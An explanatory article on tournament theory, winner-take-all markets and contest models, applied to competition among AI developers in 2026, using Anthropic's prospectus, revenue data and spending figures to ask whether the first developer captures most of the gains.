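# Winner-take-all competition and tournament incentives in the race to develop advanced AI

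## Tournaments, winner-take-all markets and the contest to build advanced AI

In winner-take-all competition, a small lead over rivals brings a very large share of the rewards. Economists have studied it in sport, entertainment, executive pay and the pursuit of patents. Observers now apply the idea to the companies that build advanced AI, which spend enormous sums on chips, offer a few researchers fortunes and release new models within days of one another. If the first company to reach some decisive capability collects most of the profit, every company and its employees have a strong reason to hurry. No one yet knows whether AI will reward the leader so richly, but companies have to decide what to spend before they find out, so their expectations shape their conduct even if those expectations prove wrong.

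### Pay by output and pay by rank

In their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society*, the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook imagine two workers who assemble widgets. One finishes 101 in a week and the other 100. At an ordinary piece rate (a fixed sum per widget) of $10, they earn $1,010 and $1,000, a difference of 1 percent. Now suppose the employer keeps the same wage bill of $2,010 but announces on Monday that whoever makes more widgets by Friday will get $1,500 and the other will get $510. If both work as before, the faster worker earns $990 more than the other instead of $10 more, and would earn the same with a lead of fifty widgets as with a lead of one.

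The new rule turns the week into a tournament, a contest that rewards rank against rivals rather than the absolute amount produced. The prize is what a contestant receives for winning, here $1,500. The prize gap is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive, here $990. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that effort depends on the gap, while the level of the prizes affects only the decision to enter. A worker promised $1,500 for winning and $1,450 for losing would gladly take part but feel very little pressure to win.

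Lazear and Rosen argue that employers may pay this way because individual output can be costly to measure. Piece rates work well for salesmen because a manager can count what each one sells. It is expensive to measure what each candidate for president of a corporation would add to its profits, but a board can usually judge which candidate did best in a more junior post. Their main illustration is a vice-president whose salary triples on the day he is promoted to president, although his skills have not tripled. On their account, the president's salary is a prize that benefits the firm largely by encouraging everyone who hopes to win it to work harder.

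In their model, chance alone also decides who wins when two contestants have the same costs and choose the same effort, yet the winner still takes the whole prize gap. A large difference in pay is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in ability.

"Contest" is the broader word. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser use it in *Economic Contests* for any situation in which a person's reward depends on performance relative to others, such as elections and classes graded on a curve.

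### Markets in which nobody sets the prize

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the employer sets the prizes. A firm that sets too wide a gap between them pushes its workers to put in more effort than their output is worth, and it loses them to a competitor with a narrower gap. Because of this competition between firms, Lazear and Rosen conclude that tournaments can be as efficient as piece rates.

In a winner-take-all market, a small lead in performance brings a very large share of the rewards. Technology and demand determine the size of that share, rather than a designer. Frank and Cook, in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), argued that such markets had spread far beyond sport and show business. Their opening chapter, *Winner-Take-All Markets* (1995), covers law, journalism, medicine, investment banking, publishing and higher education, among other fields.

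Such markets usually have two features, which Frank, in *Success and Luck* (2016), illustrates separately. Rewards depend on relative performance: the tennis player Steffi Graf earned considerably more in the year after April 1993 than in the year before, although her play had hardly changed, partly because an attacker had stabbed her rival Monica Seles and put her out of the game. Rewards also pile up in few hands. Piano-making was once a local trade, since pianos cost so much to ship. As canals, railways and roads cut the cost, makers who had each enjoyed a local monopoly had to fight one another, and those with even a slight edge went on to capture most of the industry's income. (The phrase "winner-take-all" exaggerates. Second-rank soloists still earn a living from classical music, just a far smaller one than the stars do.)

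Frank and Cook's broader claim is that the distribution of opportunities has changed without a change in the distribution of talent. Recording, broadcasting and software let the best performer in a field serve customers whom lesser performers used to serve. They argue that this causes waste as well as inequality. If every sprinter takes steroids, the finishing order may stay the same while everyone's health gets worse. Talented people also crowd into fields with a few very large prizes, which leaves other fields short of talent. Frank and Cook (2013), in an article also called *Winner-Take-All Markets*, set out general conditions under which markets organised like tournaments attract too many resources, and they favour agreements that shrink the top prizes or restrain some forms of rivalry.

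The mechanism seems sound, but how far it had spread through the economy by 1995 is much less certain. *Losing Argument*, a hostile review of the book in *Reason*, found nothing in it beyond anecdotes about film stars and athletes, and argued that the stars' pay rose because cartels that had held it down, such as the Hollywood studio system, collapsed. Frank later cited firmer data from the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, who found that the pay of chief executives at large American companies grew sixfold between 1980 and 2003, roughly in line with the companies' market value. That is what one would expect if small differences in talent matter more in bigger firms. However, the data cover only one occupation, and other critics attribute the same rise to executives who fill their boards with friends. Frank replies that executives have always done so, which is a fair answer to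 why pay rose but does not show that the boards had no part in it.

### Races to be first

In a patent race, companies compete to be the first to invent and patent something. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for the telephone on February 14, 1876. Bell received the patent and built a famous company, while Gray is now known mainly as his rival. A patent race resembles a tournament because the prize depends on who finishes first and the contestants don't control the rules. The law determines how much protection the winner gets, and the value of that protection depends on customer demand.

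Economic models of such races usually assume that the loser receives nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, shows that this assumption strongly affects how much effort firms make. He compares the effort of two rival firms with the effort that would maximise their joint gain. In one numerical example, the winner gets a payoff of 0.23 and the loser gets zero, and each firm makes almost twice the jointly optimal effort. In another, the loser can copy the invention at once and for free, so both get 0.23. Each firm then makes little more than half the jointly optimal effort, because each would rather wait for the other to do the work. A valuable invention therefore produces an intense race only if the loser ends up worse off than the winner.

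Real patent races are also less clear-cut than the models. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched American patent records for pairs of applications that claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. They found that 10 to 11 percent of all patents were in a race. Most of these races had no clear finish, because the patent office keeps an application secret for up to about 18 months, during which a beaten rival may carry on without knowing that it has lost, and the loser often still gets a narrower patent on whatever the winner did not claim. Winners were 11 percent more likely than losers to do related follow-on research. But Thompson and Kuhn found no effect of a single win on a firm's profits or total research spending, and noted that the largest firms win and lose about equally often. The AI case differs because a company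 that believes it is in one decisive race cannot treat a defeat as minor, as a company with hundreds of projects can.

### Two linked contests in AI

AI companies compete for customers and to be first to automate AI research. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several finish lines that people have in mind: the best models, the best test scores, talent, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn). Companies are increasingly open about the last of these. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement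 and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. No company has achieved it yet, as CBS News noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Researchers compete for posts at frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time), computing power for their experiments, equity and reputation. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at once. If the company chooses by merit, the researcher with the eleventh-best proposal gets no run, even if that proposal is almost as good as the tenth. Equity ties researchers' wealth to their employer's rank. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* observed that stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could make many of their employees very wealthy.

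This contest among people is partly a tournament that managers design and partly a market. Managers decide who gets promoted and how much more a senior post pays, but they have far less control over what a rival will offer the same person. A company that narrowed its pay gaps might therefore lose its best people.

The contest among companies feeds the contest among people through the size of the expected prize. Suppose that winning is worth $1 trillion to a company and that one researcher would raise its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. On those invented figures the researcher is worth $1 billion to the company, however slight the edge over the next candidate. Epoch AI makes the argument without a calculation: automating a large part of human labour might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year to a winner, so companies will pay a great deal for anything that improves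 their odds a little. It offers the $100 million packages with which Meta allegedly tried to hire researchers away from OpenAI as a case in point. Hiring from a direct rival, or poaching, has a further attraction in a race, since it may also lower the rival's chances. (A researcher's pay has other sources too, including team management and knowledge of experiments that competitors have not run.)

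People can change the contest among companies in turn. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which has since become OpenAI's closest competitor.

### The contestants in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lead the field and are nearly level. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts their best public models at about 174 each on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute. He reports annualised revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and values each company at a little over $1.2 trillion. The revenue figures are not directly comparable because, according to Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI subtracts the partners' share.

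Google competes with its Gemini 4 models, Meta with its Muse models, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) with Grok. The Chinese contestants include Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A laggard (a contestant that is behind the leader but can still win) seldom waits long for a chance to catch up. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between November 9 and 18, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

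Some of the competitors have financial ties to one another, however. Google owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it and resells its models. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to the prospectus as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If Anthropic wins, Google's shares in it gain value, while SpaceXAI earns large fees whoever wins. Both companies would therefore lose less by being beaten, so their prize gap is narrower than that of a rival with no such ties to Anthropic.

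### What winning would bring

"Winning" could mean as little as a product lead that lasts until a rival's next release. It could also mean a lasting monopoly, in which customers, data or scale keep later arrivals out, or a lead that grows by itself because the winner's AI improves AI faster than competitors can follow. There have been plenty of temporary leads so far. According to Mint, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly triple Anthropic's, but Anthropic pulled ahead within a year on the strength of its coding tools. Nobody has yet had a lead that grows by itself, so we can learn less about that kind from these examples.

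The larger the prize a company expects, and the less it expects from second place, the more it can justify spending on chips, data centres and researchers. Researchers' pay rises as rivals bid for them, which draws them from one company to another and out of universities. The prize can also change what they work on, since a company that is behind and would gain little from second place has reason to back a long shot that might put it ahead. Safety comes under pressure because a competitor may get there first while a company spends an extra month on testing. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while it acknowledged that capability could outpace safety.

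## How much of the gains goes to the first developer

A short lead is worth a great deal if being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead, and much less if rivals catch up within weeks. Several things could make an AI company's lead last, though each works only under certain conditions: the high fixed cost of training a model, access to computing power, learning from users, customers' reluctance to switch, and AI that speeds up work on the next model.

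Much of the best evidence on those conditions comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document that an American company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026 and published the filing on October 26. An amendment on November 2 added most of the missing financial information, including third-quarter results, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Another amendment followed on November 10. A company is liable for false statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than the earlier leaks, although no auditor has yet checked the 2026 quarters. The rest of the document needs more care, because Anthropic wants its prospects to look large to potential buyers and its lawyers want to list every conceivable danger so that no shareholder can later claim ignorance.

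### What could make a lead last

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand customers use it or a million. Suppose that training costs $6 billion and that serving customers takes 40 cents of every dollar of sales. A company with $30 billion in sales has $18 billion left after serving customers and $12 billion after also paying for training. A company with $10 billion in sales only breaks even. The bigger company can spend its profit on a better model, or cut prices to a level at which the smaller one loses money. But this advantage shuts rivals out only if a competitive model stays expensive relative to the whole market. On these invented figures, a $15 billion market has room for one company and a $150 billion market has room for fifteen, unless companies respond to the bigger market by training far more expensive models.

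Anthropic's accounts show its computing and infrastructure costs falling from 1,056 percent of revenue in 2023 to 160 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In dollars, those costs rose from about $430 million in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025 and nearly $8 billion in the first half of 2026, but revenue rose faster. The ratio combines the cost of training models with the cost of running them, so we can't use it to work out what it costs Anthropic to serve one more customer.

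That cost is close to zero for ordinary software, but clearly not for AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, along with $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

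Anthropic adds that short-term capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. This is one way a lead could reinforce itself, because a leader can more easily persuade suppliers and lenders that it will still be in business in ten years, and so can sign long contracts and pay less. (Anthropic has now committed about $900 billion, mostly for computing.) This could help a lead last only if chips stay scarce and the leader gets capacity that its rivals cannot match. Chips do seem scarce, but rivals also have a lot of money to spend. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives Google's plans to raise $80 billion,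 announced in mid-2026, as a reason Anthropic's lead might not last.

Anthropic also depends on some of the companies it competes with. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Financial Express. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these companies could favour their own models on price, placement and access to computing power. If computing power decides the race, the advantage may go to whichever company owns the data centres, even if it doesn't have the best model.

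Users could also help a leader by showing it where its model fails. The developer can use what it learns to train a better version, which attracts more users. This loop protects a lead only if more data still helps a company that already has a lot, rivals can't get similar data elsewhere, and customers let the developer use theirs. OpenAI's recent history suggests that the loop is fairly weak, since Anthropic has roughly matched its revenue despite ChatGPT's enormous head start in users. The evidence isn't decisive, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and may have learned more about it from programmers than OpenAI did from the general public. Customers can also object if a developer keeps too much of their data. Mowshowitz lists problems over data retention with the Claude Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's disappointing third quarter.

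Switching costs can also protect the first developer's lead. A business that has built its software around one model, tested it and trained its staff on it may keep using it even when a competitor's model is slightly better. The lead lasts as long as switching costs more than the better model is worth to the customer. Anthropic's contracts do little to raise that cost. About 83 percent of its 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage, Huxiu reports, and many large customers had no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its revenue that year. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was less concentrated, with the five largest customers accounting for about a quarter, but losing any one of them could still hurt Anthropic.

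Anthropic's net revenue retention, reported in the prospectus, is weak evidence that its customers are locked in. The measure compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. It was about 900 percent in September 2026, which means these customers were spending about nine times as much as before. They are clearly not leaving, but they may have increased their spending at OpenAI just as quickly. The figure reflects how much more AI businesses are using, and it would be much the same whether switching was hard or easy.

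Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. This suggests that customers can easily switch to another developer, since a company with captive customers could make them wait for new models.

### What spreads the gains

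A follower can learn some of what the leader paid to find out by training its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method known as distillation. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Adam Levine of Barron's, in a column carried by Mint, thinks these customers probably include other AI labs that train on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, that share comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of this came from distillation rather than other breaches. If Levine is right, competitors are paying Anthropic for the means to catch up with it. Anthropic could prevent this by keeping its best models off the market, but it would lose the revenue that funds the next one.

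People leak as well, since researchers who change employers take methods with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

Open-weight models limit what a leader can charge. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without paying the developer for each use. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best models of any kind by about four months. A customer who doesn't need the newest abilities can wait that long and then buy them from the cheapest host, so the leader has a temporary monopoly that it must renew with every release. The practical lag may be longer than the estimate, which is based on test scores, because a model can match another on tests but do worse at long or unusual jobs. The lag could also grow if open-model developers stopped publishing their best work, or if frontier developers stopped selling the models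 that others learn from.

Many customers don't have to buy from only one developer. A business can send its hardest tasks to one model and routine work to a cheaper one, and cloud marketplaces make this easier by selling several developers' models through one account. A developer that lags behind can therefore keep earning money from tasks its models do well enough, and use that money to stay in the race.

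Price competition passes much of the remaining gain to customers. Moonshot already charges half as much as Anthropic, and Anthropic promoted the cost and speed of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 when it released them on November 9, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

In its prospectus, Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low. The figure covers everyone's gains, including those of the businesses that use AI and their customers. A technology can be worth trillions to the world while the companies that sell it compete away most of their profit. A large total therefore doesn't show that the first developer will become enormously rich. That conclusion requires a separate argument that competition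 will fail.

### Leads and revenue so far

No company has stayed in front for longer and longer, as one would if the forces of concentration already dominated. Epoch AI found that the lead on its capability index, which combines results from many tests into one score, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of those changes may mean little, because two models with nearly identical scores can swap places. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would not show a company that was well ahead in private. Still, such frequent changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that a small lead in the product market grows by itself.

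The same pattern has continued since June 2026, when Axios put Anthropic in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 5.5, and by November the two companies' best public models were level on Epoch AI's index.

Revenue seems to follow these changes quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 144 percent, from $4.73 billion at the start of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, but grew only 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with several Claude models that users disliked and with the strength of Astra, and expects Opus 5.5 to bring a recovery. Other observers attribute the slowdown to the season. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and 47 percent in three months would be high growth for almost any other company. Still, if Mowshowitz is right, a few months with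 a weaker model can slow a leader's growth considerably.

So far, however, demand has grown fast enough for both Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, as Hindustan Times reports, and has since reached $81 billion. OpenAI's is about $70 billion, roughly five times what it earned in the whole of 2025. In a winner-take-all market, Anthropic's growth would have reduced OpenAI's sales.

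The same figures give a crude measure of market share. Anthropic's part of the two companies' combined revenue rose from about a quarter in 2025 to 54 percent of the latest annualised total. This leaves out Google and all other developers, and the two companies count sales differently. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, includes its cloud partners' cut in revenue and then books it as a marketing cost. If cloud marketplaces still bring in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue, its lead over OpenAI would disappear once the partners' cut exceeded about 28 percent of those sales, so it is uncertain which company is bigger.

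A small group of companies does very well in the product market, and their ranking keeps changing. Anthropic had revenue of only $41 million in 2023, which suggests that a newcomer with a good enough model could threaten even a large commercial lead.

### A one-off prize for automating research

The companies may also be racing toward recursive self-improvement, which none of these figures measure. It might let the company with the best model widen its lead over everyone else. Customers would then matter much less, because the most valuable use of the model would be inside the company.

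Faster progress does not by itself make a lead permanent. If two companies follow the same path two months apart, and some measure of capability doubles every four months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the leader becomes four times as capable, but the follower still reaches every level two months later. For the lead to last, the leader has to use its temporary advantage to hold the follower back, perhaps by taking its customers, outbidding it for chips, hiring its staff, or using a much more capable system in some more drastic way.

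Better AI must also speed up the part of research that limits progress. If experiments are waiting for chips, an AI that writes code faster will not help much. Each improvement must not make the next one so much harder that progress slows again. And the leader has to keep its best model away from competitors, who could otherwise buy access and use it to speed up their own research.

According to Anthropic figures cited in Levine's column in Mint, Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But nothing suggests that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast. Either much of the extra code has little value, or something other than writing code now holds research back.

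Rijo reports that in the amendment of November 2, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Anthropic wrote that definition and will judge for itself whether it has been met, but it added the forecast to a document for which it is legally liable, a week after publishing a version without it.

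The passages that other writers quote from the filing only partly support Mowshowitz's bolder reading. They support his view that the business plan rests on recursive self-improvement better than his view that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". This clearly shows the company saying that it relies on AI to build AI, though the quote comes from a warning about what could go wrong if the models misbehave. CBS News describes another warning, that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. The passage about the steady cadence of releases comes closest to supporting the view about losing to rivals. If Anthropic needs frequent new models to compete,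 and AI does more and more of the work on them, then a company that fell behind in automating research would probably fall behind in the market as well. That inference is reasonable, but weaker than the claim Mowshowitz attributes to the company.

Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, quote Anthropic's belief that AI will transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* quotes a phrase from the company's filing about "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". Both statements are about what AI could do, and neither explains why the first company to build it should keep more of the benefit than the second.

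The 17 changes of lead are some evidence of where developers would start in the contest for this larger prize. If the leaders are still only weeks apart when one of them automates its research, the others will probably be close to doing the same, and the winner will have little time to make its lead permanent. This makes a lasting monopoly less likely, unless progress then becomes extremely fast.

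Those changes all took place while people still directed most of the research, so they tell us much less about what will happen when people no longer do. A company that falls behind in the product market gets another chance every few weeks, but it might never catch up with a rival that has a decisive lead in automated research. Competitors have also caught up partly because the leaders sell their models. A company that believed it was about to pull away could stop selling its best model, which would keep competitors from distilling it and outsiders from seeing how far ahead it was. An index of public models might then show a close race while the real gap grew.

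Looking only at the product market could also make the prize seem more secure than it is. A government would have strong reasons to intervene if a company had a decisive system, and Nolan includes possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus. If the state took control of the system, the company's shareholders would not gain much, although some of its leaders might still care a great deal about having been first.

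More direct evidence would come from a lead that lasted for a year, an open-model lag that lengthened as AI took over more research, or a frontier developer that kept its best model for its own use for commercial reasons. (Anthropic already limits Mythos to vetted organisations, but it does so because of what the model can do in cybersecurity and biomedicine.)

### Why belief in the prize is enough

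Companies can't wait for that evidence, because data centres take years to build. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was a greater risk. He said a company that planned for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in five years would be unprepared if it arrived in three.

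His reasoning can justify enormous spending even if superintelligence will probably not come early. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, and that building late costs the company $4 trillion if it comes early. Building early is then the better bet as long as the chance of an early arrival is above about 5 percent. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that a company that builds early will win, which is far too generous when several companies make the same calculation.

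Anthropic's behaviour is harder to trace to the same belief. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down, and Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 and, in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had earlier said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. That may reflect a belief in one decisive race, but it may also reflect ordinary competition for customers who leave when a better model appears, and Anthropic had a good commercial reason to hurry after the third quarter. Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence of such a belief because he was talking about superintelligence and accepted that the money might be wasted.

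Belief in a huge prize can also make the market more concentrated. Companies that hold this belief bid more for chips and researchers, which raises the cost of competing for everyone. A company that expects only ordinary profits may then drop out, leaving fewer contestants and a larger share for each.

Investors appear less convinced than the people who run these companies. Before the listing, some had talked of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion. By late October some put it at about $1.5 trillion, and the top of the price range that Anthropic set on November 10 implied about $1.02 trillion. If winning were worth $50 trillion to Anthropic's shareholders, a price of $1.02 trillion would put its chance of winning at no more than about 2 percent, even if the rest of the business were worth nothing. (Investors also discount for delay and risk, so their actual estimate could be higher.)

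But shareholders have limited power over the pace of AI development. Anthropic's seven founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. A few people who believe in the prize can therefore keep a company in the race even if most of its investors do not believe in it.

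## How the size of the prize sets effort and spending

How much a company should spend to win a prize it believes is huge depends on how much better off the winner will be than the loser, and on how much an extra dollar or hour of work improves its odds. The calculation is simplest for two workers competing for one promotion.

### Effort, luck and the prize gap

Lazear and Rosen assume that a worker's output is effort plus luck. The first worker produces m₁ + e₁, where m₁ is effort and e₁ is luck, and the second produces m₂ + e₂. Whoever produces more receives W₁ and the other receives W₂. Effort costs the worker C(m), and each additional unit costs more than the one before.

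The first worker wins if m₁ − m₂ is greater than e₂ − e₁, that is, if any advantage in effort outweighs the rival's advantage in luck. If P is the probability of that, the first worker can expect

W₂ + P × (W₁ − W₂) − C(m₁).

The worker gets at least W₂ either way, so effort pays only through its influence on P. One more unit of effort changes the result only when the two would otherwise have nearly tied. The probability of such a near-tie, per unit of effort, is the density of the luck difference, g. Two equally able workers choose the same effort, so they tie when the difference in luck is zero. Each of them therefore works until

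C′(m) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

The left side is marginal cost, the cost to the worker of the last unit of effort. The right side is the prize gap times the density at zero, which is how much that unit adds to expected pay.

Frank and Cook's widget makers competed for a pay gap of $990. Suppose the difference in their luck is equally likely to take any value between 50 widgets in one worker's favour and 50 in the other's. An extra widget then raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth $9.90, so each worker carries on until the next widget would take more than $9.90 worth of effort. If the employer doubles the gap, an extra widget is worth $19.80. If luck instead varies twice as widely, an extra widget adds only half a percentage point, which is worth $4.95. To get the same effort as a $10 piece rate would produce, the employer can set the gap at $1,000, and can widen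 it if luck starts to matter more.

A large prize justifies a large effort only if the effort has a reasonable chance of changing who wins. If winning the AI race is worth $1 trillion more than losing it, spending another $1 billion on computing power is worthwhile if it has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the winner, but not if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

### Buying a chance of winning

To apply this to companies, economists need a contest success function, a rule that turns each contestant's spending into a probability of winning. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 work. In a Tullock contest, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a company that spends $2 billion of a $10 billion total has a one in five chance of winning. Stergios Skaperdas later derived a family of such formulas from a few basic assumptions, including that doubling everyone's spending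 leaves everyone's chances unchanged.

Let V be the prize, x the company's own spending and R the total spending of its rivals. If losers get nothing, the company's expected profit is V × x/(x + R) − x. It should raise its spending until the last dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × R/(x + R)² = 1. With n equal companies, each one spends V × (n − 1)/n². For a prize of $900 billion, that gives:

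| Equal rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Share of the prize | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $225 billion | $450 billion | 50% | $225 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $600 billion | 67% | $100 billion |
| 10 | $81 billion | $810 billion | 90% | $9 billion |

None of the three companies in the middle row can raise its expected profit by changing its spending while the others stay at $200 billion. If one spends $300 billion, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 43 percent, but its expected profit falls to about $86 billion. If it spends only $100 billion, its expected profit falls to $80 billion. Yet all three would gain if they could agree to spend half as much, because each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning.

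Rent dissipation is the share of the prize that contestants together spend trying to win it. It rises with the number of rivals, even though each one spends less, and falls when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. If each loser kept something worth $450 billion, that gap would be $450 billion instead of $900 billion, and three rivals would spend $100 billion each.

Tullock's formula only partly supports the common description of the AI race as an arms race, in which each company spends more because the others do. Once rivals' spending is high enough, further increases give a company reason to spend less. If the two rivals in the example raised their combined spending from $400 billion to $500 billion, the third company would do best to cut its own from $200 billion to about $171 billion, because its money would now buy a smaller improvement in its odds. If they spent $900 billion,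 it should stay out.

Contestants can sensibly spend more together than the whole prize if they expect to recover some of the money, for example by renting out surplus data centres. If every company could recover half its spending, win or lose, the three rivals would spend $400 billion each, or $1.2 trillion for a prize of $900 billion. They would still lose only $600 billion between them. Some of that loss would become profit for chip suppliers, because the companies would bid up the price of scarce chips.

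In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a formula of this kind in their leading example, but the two companies developing a dangerous technology divide the prize in proportion instead of competing for all of it. A company that cares only about its average profit should spend the same in both cases, because a one-third chance of $900 billion is worth as much to it as a certain $300 billion. Heavy spending is therefore not good evidence that a market is winner-take-all. Companies would spend just as heavily when competing for market share.

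Under Tullock's formula, a company that spends half as much as its only rival still wins one time in three. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and the others lose everything they spent. Suppose two companies compete this way for a prize worth $900 billion. If both plan to spend $400 billion, either can win outright by spending slightly more. The bidding climbs until one of them would rather spend nothing, at which point the other could win with a dollar. The only stable outcome is for each to pick an amount at random between zero and $900 billion. Together they then spend $900 billion on average, which is the entire prize, and half the time they spend more.

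AI seems closer to Tullock's contest, because money doesn't reliably buy first place. Meta plans to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, while Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of the year was about $9 billion, and Anthropic has the stronger models. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is enormous. When luck and skill matter more, contestants waste less of the prize trying to outspend one another.

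### When spending brings the invention forward

In a Tullock contest, spending affects only who gets the prize. Research spending can also make an invention arrive sooner, and models of patent races include this effect.

In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each company pays once at the start for a certain rate of success, and could then make the discovery at any moment. Its chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the companies' rates, so if success rates are proportional to spending, the result is Tullock's formula again. As more companies enter, each one spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption by having companies pay as they go until someone wins. Each company then spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, partly because a shorter race means it pays for less time.

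AI companies buy computing capacity through both long commitments and contracts they can cancel. Anthropic owes at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, but it can leave its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. A new rival would therefore tend to discourage long commitments and speed up spending that companies can stop at short notice.

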